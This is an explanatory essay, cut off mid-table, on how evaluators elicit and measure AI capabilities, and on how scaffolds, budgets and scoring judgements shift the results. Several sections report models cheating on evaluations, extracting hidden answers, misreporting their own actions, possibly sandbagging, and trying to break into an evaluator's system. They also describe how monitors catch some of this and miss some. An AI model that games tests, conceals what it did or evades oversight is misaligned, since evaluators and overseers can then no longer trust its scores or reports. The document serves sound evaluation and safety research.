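# The expertise needed to design AI capability evaluations

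## What a capability evaluation measures and where the evaluator's skill enters

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as repair software, plan a laboratory experiment or break into a computer network. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it, and regulators have started to rely on them too. The people who run the test strongly affect the result. They write the model's instructions, pick its tools, set its time limit and judge its work, and a model that fails under one person's choices can succeed under another's.

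### One model, one software fault

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of programming problems drawn from faults that users reported in open-source Python projects and programmers later fixed. One fault was in Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose log-in function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. Programmers fixed it by adding a short check that makes the function stop early. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model gets the user's report and the code from before the repair, and must change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the faulty code and pass once the fault is fixed, and the rest check that the change has broken nothing else. A repair counts only if it passes every test.

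A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a *scaffold*, a program around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage long tasks. In the Django case, the scaffold would send the model's commands to a computer and return the results. Evaluators limit the model's effort with a *token budget*, the amount of text it may read and write during the task, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The *transcript* is the full record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and result. The *score* summarizes many attempts as a number, usually the share of tasks passed.

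A *capability* is what the model can do under some reasonable way of using it, which may be more than it did in one test. Suppose the model edits the log-in function and submits the repair without running the code, missing a typing error it made. It might have caught the error if it had been told to run the code first. Submitting without running the code was a *propensity*, something the model tends to do when left to choose, and the low score reflects that tendency more than any inability to fix the log-in fault.

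*Elicitation* means bringing out a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists some common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score better elicitation would have produced.

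The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that developers who follow it are complying with the Act, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive. The Code's glossary defines "model elicitation" as technical work "to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range of these "that can likely be attained". (Affordances are things like access to tools and computing power.) This definition is broader than the British usage because it includes propensities. The phrase "can likely be attained" is probably the most important part, because what can be attained depends on who is trying and with what resources.

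### Capability as the best score a budget allows

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) say they believe most practitioners work on the assumption that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions, which include prompts, scaffolds and settings. Adding a limit on effort turns this into a quantity that someone could try to measure.

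Let *b* be an effort budget, covering staff time, money, computing power and access to the model. Let *E(b)* be the set of elicitation methods that the budget allows, and *S(e)* the expected score under method *e*, meaning the average over very many runs. Then the model's capability under that budget is

C(b) = the maximum of S(e) over all e in E(b).

No evaluator tries every method in *E(b)*, and an untried method might do better, so the evaluator's result is a lower bound on *C(b)*. Suppose a model repairs 40% of faults from a bare prompt, 55% when it can run the code, and 70% when it can also compare three attempts. An evaluator who stops at the second method reports 55%, which leaves an elicitation gap of 15 points. In practice, *E(b)* can be modest. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests advanced models, published guidelines for this kind of work and hoped, in a companion guide, that a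 small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month.

Sometimes evaluators narrow the search on purpose. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety runs every model in the same plain command-line scaffold instead of the developers' own. This is sensible for ranking models, but it gives each model's score under one method, and the restriction may lower some models' scores more than others'.

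The lower bound holds only if the score is right, and one of the two main reasons a score comes out too high is luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that emits tokens at random. Given enough tries, it would print any answer, including the Django repair. Luck can also raise the score when an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the best result, because the winning prompt tends to be lucky as well as good. The standard remedy is to improve the elicitation on a *development set* of tasks and take the final measurement on a separate *test set*.

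The other way is for a model to pass without using the skill being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, given a fragment of the Django complaint, could reproduce the exact human fix. The model had evidently seen the fix in training, so passing that task is evidence of memory and little evidence of skill at repair. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped a successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' own change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

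Scoring errors can also make a model's score too low. In another SWE-bench task, the hidden tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a model can write a correct repair and fail for choosing a different name. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, but it does mean that a good part of what looked like the model's remaining weakness came from flaws in the benchmark. In July 2026 the company audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had been recommending as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, some because strict tests reject correct repairs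 and others because thin tests accept incomplete ones.

*E(b)* also should not contain every prompt, because some prompts give the answer away. Harding and Sharadin's example is an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, followed by the question "What is 23 + 34?" The model answers correctly without adding the numbers. So "reasonable way of using it" has to exclude methods that do the task for the model, and the evaluator has to judge which methods those are. For example, it is fair to advise a model to run its code before submitting on any repair task, but advising it to check for a missing username gives away most of the Django repair.

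### Why a failure needs more support than a success

A model needs only one working method to succeed. If the transcript shows the model finding and repairing a fault, and the tests are sound, then the model can repair that fault, however clumsy the rest of the evaluation was. This success alone does not establish how well the model would do on other tasks.

A failure is harder to interpret. For one failed task the explanation may be trivial: *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists chance variation, ambiguous wording and a program that misreads the answer. But even consistent failure leaves open whether some untried method would have worked. This matters most in safety testing, where the hoped-for conclusion is negative. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions behind that conclusion. Evaluators think of ways in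 which a model could cause harm, design safer test tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they treat it as safe in that respect. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The model failed the test tasks under every method the evaluators tried.
2. If any method within the budget would have worked, the evaluators would have found it.
3. A model that could do the harmful thing could also do the test tasks.
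4. The test tasks cover every route to the harm.
5. So nobody with that budget can get the model to cause the harm.

The evaluators observed only what the first line describes. Barnett and Thiergart call the other premises adequate capability elicitation, proxy task validity and comprehensive threat modelling, and each depends on somebody's expertise. To defend the claim that success at the test tasks is necessary for the harm, evaluators have to understand the harmful task about as well as the people who might attempt it. If a shortcut bypasses the tested skill, the model can fail the test and still be dangerous.

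The premise about elicitation has failed in practice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of security hole. A later project put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The model is old now, but anyone who took 5% as the limit of its ability would have badly underestimated it.

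Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be. That seems right if an upper bound means a guarantee, but a failed search can still be informative. Let *d* be the probability that the evaluators' search would have found the capability if it were there. Leaving scoring errors aside, a model without the capability always fails, while a model with it fails with probability 1 − *d*. A failed search therefore multiplies the odds that the capability is absent by 1/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.5, the odds double; at 0.95, they rise twentyfold; near zero, they barely change. The evaluator's skill affects *d*, but *d* is hard to know.

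METR partly addresses this in its guidelines by asking evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team later tries to beat their score. If second teams usually fail, that is some evidence that *d* is high. METR concedes that a team trying a hundred strategies might still find one that produces a large gain within a week, and does not ask evaluators to rule that out. It also called its recommendations informed guesses, because it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method.

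### Which budget, and whose?

The formula gives a different answer for each budget, so an evaluator has to know whose use of the model is in question.

Evaluators often want to know what typical users will get. The right test is then the product as people will receive it, with its usual scaffold, instructions and refusals. The quantity of interest is an average over the ways people actually use the model, not a maximum, so extreme elicitation would overstate it. The EU Code similarly requires that elicitation match the model's expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolding or tools.

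If the threat is a skilled adversary, the evaluator has to search thoroughly for ways to draw out the model's capabilities. A skilled adversary may write prompts that get around refusals, build a better scaffold and pay for more computation. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors vary in their ability to use elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources, so the elicitation budget for a lone amateur is much smaller than for a state. The Code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators must do better than attackers, and that they can if they get versions of the model without safety training, and the means to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears once the developer releases the model's weights (the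 numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them.

A broader question is what the model could do after further training. METR's reasons for asking it are that a developer may publish the weights, a thief may take them, or the developer's own staff may modify the model. *E(b)* then includes *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards. Refusals matter little here because METR expects a small amount of fine-tuning to remove them.

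All of these questions assume a human user, whose resources set the budget. Barnett and Thiergart point out that no such limit applies when the worry is a model that causes harm on its own. Such a model could use abilities that no evaluator brought out, or deliberately underperform during the test, so evaluators would have to bring out close to its full capability to be reassured. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify claiming that evaluators have done this.

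### Who runs evaluations, and what they need to know

Developers such as OpenAI test their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR also test them. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' ability to speed up AI research. Commercial firms build benchmarks and publish rankings; Scale AI, for instance, released SWE-Bench Pro.

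Academics publish many evaluations of language models but often report little about elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. Among the full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. In their view, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) similarly recommends that developers publish capability as a lower bound, along with the test conditions.

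Evaluators need five kinds of knowledge to make that bound tight. They need to diagnose failures, which mostly means reading transcripts closely enough to tell a bug or a bad habit from something the model cannot do. Their skill with prompts, tools and scaffolds determines how much of *E(b)* they search. Knowing how to fine-tune models and study *model internals* (the weights, and the activations they produce as the model runs) lets them use methods that are unavailable through prompting. They need subject expertise to design tasks and mark the results, since only someone who knows the Django code well can say whether an unfamiliar repair is wrong or merely different. Finally, they need to know how people deploy models so that they can choose which budget and scaffold to test.

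## Telling a fixable failure from a real limit

A failed run scores zero whether the model refused the task, ran out of tokens or misunderstood the problem. Someone has to read the transcript to find out which. In the Django example, a reminder to run the code would probably have fixed the attempt that failed on a typing error. There may be no known way to fix an attempt in which the model uses its whole budget rewriting the database code because it never located the fault.

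METR's 2024 guidelines were the first to explain in detail how to sort failures like these and what to do with each kind. METR wrote them mainly with autonomous models in mind, but the method should work for other capabilities too.

### METR's procedure

Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. METR asks that the model have at least some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and a scaffold that lets it reason in writing, run commands and keep track of long tasks. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, evaluators use whichever performs best. The model should also be no worse than its predecessors at basics such as formatting its commands correctly. These requirements make it harder for a developer to cheat by tweaking a model to fail the particular test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

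The evaluators then run the model on the development set, read the failures and sort them into three groups:

- A *spurious failure* comes from a bug, a refusal or an easily corrected habit. The scaffold cuts off half the instructions, say, or the model wrongly insists that it can't use the internet. A little training, a scaffold change or a bug fix cures the problem, and the same cure works on nearly all other tasks.
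- A *real failure* has no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or can't make use of something it read earlier. METR puts "real" in quotation marks, because a much better scaffold might still remove the problem.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. For example, a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on this task and hurt on tasks where care pays off.

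The evaluators keep improving the set-up until they have dealt with all the spurious failures. They also work on the other kinds of failure, but may stop once they have addressed every major type, or the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

On the test set, evaluators can fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. For tradeoffs, evaluators decide during development whether to repair them at test time as if they were spurious, or to repair them only on the development set and accept whatever failures remain. An outside reviewer can then read the test transcripts and check that every failed run has a written explanation that fits the scheme.

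METR also lists red flags. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task, the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing or a lucky guess may earn high marks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have tuned the scaffold to particular tasks. If the total score falls significantly when evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming, because fixing spurious failures should raise the score. Evaluators should first try the whole procedure on a familiar reference model. They could also try it on a model trained to hide its abilities until it sees a password.

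Finally, the evaluators write a report explaining every test run that fell short of full marks. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that any safety margin they added for future improvements is large enough. METR would like someone to compare the projections with what models later achieve.

If a model attempts 100 tasks five times each and fails half the runs, someone has to read 250 transcripts, some of them very long, to explain the failures. METR's companion protocol assumes a budget of a few million dollars for the whole evaluation.

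METR warned that its recommendations were informed guesses, and this applies especially to the three groups of failures. METR had not confirmed by experiment that the groups are natural clusters, or that failures in each respond to elicitation as expected.

### One set of runs, three scores

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each and the scoring program passes 40. The evaluators read the transcripts and find that 5 of the passes exploited the scorer, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file. Of the 60 failures, they judge 15 spurious, 20 tradeoffs and 25 real. They could defend any of three scores.

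| Score | What counts as a pass | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | The 35 honest passes | Exploiting the scorer doesn't demonstrate the skill, and every failure stands |
| 50 | Honest passes and the 15 spurious failures | The model would have passed these 15 without the bug, refusal or habit |
| 70 | Honest passes, spurious failures and the 20 tradeoffs | The people who matter could tailor a fix to each task |

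Chance is unlikely to explain a spread this wide. With 100 tasks and a score near 50, the standard error from sampling tasks is about 5 points, while the evaluators' judgement moves the score by 35 points. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 60, the decision would depend entirely on how the evaluators treated the 20 tradeoffs.

The score of 35 counts only what the model actually did, while the score of 50 includes a prediction that it would have passed 15 more runs. That prediction may be too high, because a model that gets past a typing error may then hit a real difficulty. If the evaluators reran those tasks with the problems fixed and the model passed 10, the score would be 45. Rerunning the tasks is therefore safer than awarding the points, when it is practical.

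The 70 is harder to defend, because there may be no single version of the agent that could reach it. If telling the model to hurry lets it pass 12 tasks on which it had run out of tokens, but makes it fail 5 that it used to pass, the net gain is 7. To count all 12, the evaluators have to assume that the user would give the instruction only where it helps. That's plausible for a criminal with one task in mind, who can spend weeks adapting the scaffold to it, but much less so for a company that wants one assistant for thousands of different jobs. So 70 may be the right estimate for a focused attacker and 50 for a general-purpose agent after modest elicitation.

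Ordinary customers will probably get a result nearer 35. Even when estimating that figure, the evaluators should fix their own bugs, because customers will encounter the model's refusals and bad habits but not faults in the test software.

### Three hard cases

METR offers a practical test for spurious habits. The mistake should recur, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct it. For example, a model that always overestimates how many tokens a task will use has a bad habit that a sentence in the prompt might fix, while a model whose estimates are wrong in both directions has a real weakness. The test works well enough for refusals and formatting errors, but some common failures could fit in more than one group.

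METR classifies abandoning a task with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, but dropping a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff. This is presumably because models also persist with hopeless approaches, so simply instructing them to persist could make things worse. A model may also stop because it couldn't generate another approach. The final message may look the same in all three cases. The evaluator can test the explanation by rerunning the task with an instruction to continue until the budget is nearly gone. If the model now solves the task, giving up was probably a habit. If it cycles through the same few ideas, it stopped because of a real limit. One rerun isn't enough, because METR found that success can vary a lot between runs even with identical agents and prompts.

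METR classifies tools that don't work properly as bugs, but if a browsing tool fails to display an important part of one particular page, METR classifies the failure as a tradeoff. An evaluator could write special code for that page, but the code wouldn't help with the next unusual page, and a score built from such repairs would overstate what the agent can do on the web generally. Whether a repair is fair depends on how widely it would help, so fixing a tool that fails on every page is obviously fair. But an attacker who needs only one page would write special code for it, so an evaluator concerned with attackers has reason to count that repair too.

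A model may fail a task because the instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the instruction is to remove duplicate customer records, and the scorer expects the newest copy of each to remain. A model that keeps the oldest copy fails. METR classifies this failure as a task bug, and therefore spurious, if the model's interpretation was reasonable. Someone has to judge whether it was, and it helps to check how skilled people handled the same instruction. Their success doesn't prove that the instruction was clear, because they may have relied on information that the model didn't have.

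Ambiguous task instructions also make it harder to say what counts as cheating. The LessWrong post *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes ten runs in which OpenAI's o3 model had to speed up a training program. An AI judge marked all ten as cheating, and in one message o3 had written "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". The post's author suspected that o3 had misunderstood the task, although METR had already tried rewording the prompt with little success. The quoted message shows that o3 was thinking about the scorer, but not whether it understood that the shortcut was forbidden.

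METR's later work suggests how much such judgements matter. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said its staff had read many of the failed runs of an earlier version. Some failures seemed genuine, but others seemed spurious because the tasks were ambiguous or assumed resources the agent lacked. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the estimated horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

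METR still kept the lower figure as its main result and warned that investigating only failed runs is a "highly biased procedure". People who look for faulty tasks only among the failures will mostly find reasons to raise the score. The exclusion raised the horizon of the earlier GPT-5 by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

It is usually better to repair the tasks for every model at once. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because of a confusing description, a scoring error or an easy way to cheat. Almost a third of the tasks therefore had to be removed or changed, although METR had already used the suite to evaluate dozens of models.

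### Memorised answers and cheating

The opposite error is to give a model credit for memorised answers or for cheating, as happened on the SWE-bench tests.

METR asks evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a task. For example, the model may quote an existing solution at length, write a working program in one go when the task normally takes trial and error, or show poor understanding throughout and still score highly. An unusually high score is not enough, since the model may just be good at the task. If the evidence holds up, the evaluators drop the task and reweight the others.

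Transcripts are less useful when a developer has trained a model on similar tasks but not on the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which the leading models of 2025 had reached, and that the topics were public. A developer could train a model on those topics, perhaps by accident. The transcripts would then show competent, honest work, but the score would still overstate the model's general ability on tasks of that length.

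Cheating usually leaves more evidence. METR's 2024 guidelines are stricter about cancelling successes than about repairing failures, because a developer who wanted a low score could declare inconvenient successes spurious. Evaluators may alter and rerun a suspicious task only if the code has a clear bug or a new human baseline shows that the task is easier than they thought. METR has since encountered models that cheat often, and it now routinely marks cheating runs as failures.

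In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs (under 4%). Marking those runs as failures cut the estimated horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Excluding the seven faulty tasks raised it by about as much. An evaluator who excluded those tasks and counted the cheating runs as successes would have reported about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double METR's main figure.

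By June 2026 the problem was much worse. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

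| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting the runs as failures gives a cautious lower bound, since the model hasn't shown that it can do those tasks without cheating. But that bound may be far below the model's real ability, because a model can cheat on a task that it could have solved anyway. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes assumes that the model could have solved every one of those tasks without cheating.

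METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Relying on the trend is uncomfortable in a safety evaluation, because a surprisingly capable model would break it.

In its November 2026 summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement mainly on the model's strong performance on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. One strong result is weak evidence about what a model can't do, and METR was accordingly tentative when it said Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

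Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8% and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

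These differences can distort a ranking. If two models pass the same share of tasks on a benchmark that nobody has checked for cheating, the one that cheats less may well be more capable. But evaluators can't correct a benchmark's scores by subtracting Gray Swan's rates, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than inflated scores. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. The opportunities to cheat also vary between benchmarks, so evaluators have to examine their own runs.

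### What automated review can and can't catch

Evaluators increasingly use one language model to read another's transcripts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming).

In the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's monitor, itself based on GPT-5, flagged 27 of the 385 runs as possible cheating. METR's staff read the 27 and confirmed 14. The monitor cut the reading by about 93%, but nearly half of its flags were wrong, and a score that relied on it alone would have penalised the model for 13 runs that the staff accepted.

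Missed cases are harder to count. The monitor caught 95% of a collection of known cheating cases from other models. If it did equally well here, it missed about one run at most. If it caught only 70%, because the new model cheated in unfamiliar ways, there were about 20 cheating runs and it missed 6. The 14 runs it caught were enough to move the time horizon by an hour, so another 6 could matter.

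METR also used the monitor to look for sandbagging in 51 transcripts where the model's reasoning was visible. It flagged 7, and people judged all 7 to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. These results are somewhat reassuring, but real sandbagging may look different from the artificial examples, especially if the model leaves its intention out of its written reasoning.

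METR found that when a model needed to reason in writing to exploit a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for a monitor to notice. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that models in its cybersecurity tests often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. The two findings are compatible. Many of the shortcuts AISI saw, such as searching the internet for a solution, probably take little thought, so the model doesn't need to write anything down. A monitor therefore has to read the model's actions as well as its reasoning, as AISI's does.

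Evaluators can't rely on a model's own account of what it did. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat some of the time, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely thought it was allowed.

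AISI also describes a run in which the score alone would have been misleading. The evaluators had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system, which set off a security alert. Neither a pass nor a failure would have shown whether the model had the capability being tested. To interpret the run correctly, someone had to discover both that the task was broken and that the model had gone far outside it.

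For these reasons, evaluators still have people check the monitors. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. NIST, the US standards institute, had people validate every case of successful cheating that its transcript tool found in past benchmark runs, and warned that the tool may have missed others.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and proposes planting shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This method reliably counts how often a model takes the planted shortcuts and could be a good way to test monitors, but it can't show that the model avoided shortcuts nobody planted.

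Automation has so far helped most with finding suspicious runs. People still have to decide whether an instruction was ambiguous, whether a repair would work on other tasks, and whether a shortcut broke the rules. They also catch bad work that involves no cheating. In 2025, METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review.

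## Choosing prompts, tools and scaffolds

Once evaluators know why a model fails, they have to decide what to change. Few can retrain the model, but they can rewrite its instructions, give it different tools, let it try again, allow it more tokens or replace the scaffold. Customers and attackers can do the same with ordinary paid access, so an evaluator who neglects these methods may underestimate what the public can already get from the model.

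### Prompts and tools

A first prompt for the Django repair might contain only the user's complaint and a request to fix it. After reading some failed runs, an evaluator might also tell the model to reproduce the fault first and to run the project's existing tests before submitting. Many lines in a good prompt correct habits that evaluators noticed in the transcripts. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) told a model to build on steps that had worked, not to repeat actions that had failed, and to return the answer without formatting or explanation. When METR tested two commercial coding agents, it added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left.

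Tools affect what a model can detect and correct. A command line lets it run its repaired code and see any error messages. With a file editor, it can replace three lines without retyping the whole file, which might introduce a new mistake.

On long tasks, the transcript can outgrow what the model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to shorten it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had the model summarise earlier steps whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Other scaffolds delete the oldest messages. Either method can lose important information, such as the one error message that explains the fault, so it's worth checking long runs for signs that the model is repeating finished work.

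Routine choices also matter, such as which company's service to use to run the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) warns that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one limits the length of its input, so evaluators should compare their early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. They should also record the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

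A set-up that suits one model may not suit another. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did better with a simple scaffold and OpenAI's GPT-5 with a more elaborate one. An evaluator who tunes the set-up for one model can't assume it tests the other fairly.

### Scaffolds as loops

Most scaffolds repeat a short cycle until the model submits an answer or runs out of tokens. They differ mainly in how much planning and checking they include between actions.

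- *ReAct* is the simplest. The model reads the task and the record so far, and chooses an action, such as running a test. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the cycle starts again.
- *Triframe*, developed by METR, deliberates before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The program carries out only the highest-rated action before repeating the cycle.
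- *Planner-then-executor* plans once. The model writes a plan without using any tools. The program then gives the plan to the model in a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out, acting and reading the results in turn.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater*, built by Starace, checks whole answers. A planner lists the next steps, an actor follows them with tools and submits an answer, and a rater accepts the answer or explains what is wrong with it. If the rater rejects it, the planner revises the list.

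In the Django case, a model in ReAct might open the log-in function, guess at the cause and edit the code straight away. In Triframe, a proposal to edit the code would compete with a proposal to reproduce the fault first. This helps if the raters rate the better proposal higher, but if they share the actors' misunderstanding, the extra copies only use up tokens.

Commercial coding agents are scaffolds too. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs a simple loop, but the model can start helpers to search the code or plan the next steps. Both come with far longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each company has tuned its agent for its own models.

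### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task on 10% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it fails ten in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. For a success rate *p* and *k* attempts, the formula is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Twenty-two attempts would raise the figure to 90%. An evaluator who runs the task once will probably record a failure, even though an attacker who can run it a few dozen times will probably succeed.

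The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy when breaking into a computer, because the attacker can see whether they got in. But someone who asks for a diagnosis ten times and gets ten different answers may have no way to tell which is right, and if they choose at random, their chance of being right is back to 10%.

An imperfect check gives a result in between. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the user stops at the first accepted answer. After at most ten attempts, the user has the right answer 46% of the time, a wrong answer 42% of the time and no accepted answer 12% of the time. The user gets the right answer almost a third less often than with a perfect checker.

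The formula also applies only to a single task, not to a benchmark average. If a model always solves 10 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 90, ten attempts at each will leave its score at 10%. If it has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is also 10%, but ten attempts will raise the score to about 45%. Evaluators have to run each task several times to tell these cases apart.

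McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI Security Institute, tested how much models benefit from being told whether their answers are correct. They let six OpenAI and Anthropic models submit answers repeatedly within a single run. Depending on the condition, the program reported whether each answer was correct or confirmed only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submission raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with correctness feedback and by 9.3 without it.

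Even the 9.3 comes from lenient scoring, which gave credit if any submitted answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. So evaluators who report the best of several attempts need to explain who would pick it out in practice.

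Evaluators can also choose whether to spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that several shorter attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and helped least where the model had to work in a persistent environment, such as a software project. A likely reason is that ten short attempts at a long repair may all end before the model finds the fault.

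### Token budgets

In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that, on short cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best current models' estimated 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. This measure is like METR's 50% time horizon, but for an 80% chance of success.

Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI estimates that they need thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

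More tokens don't always help so much. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budgets on five public benchmarks with larger ones. These are their average gains across the six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
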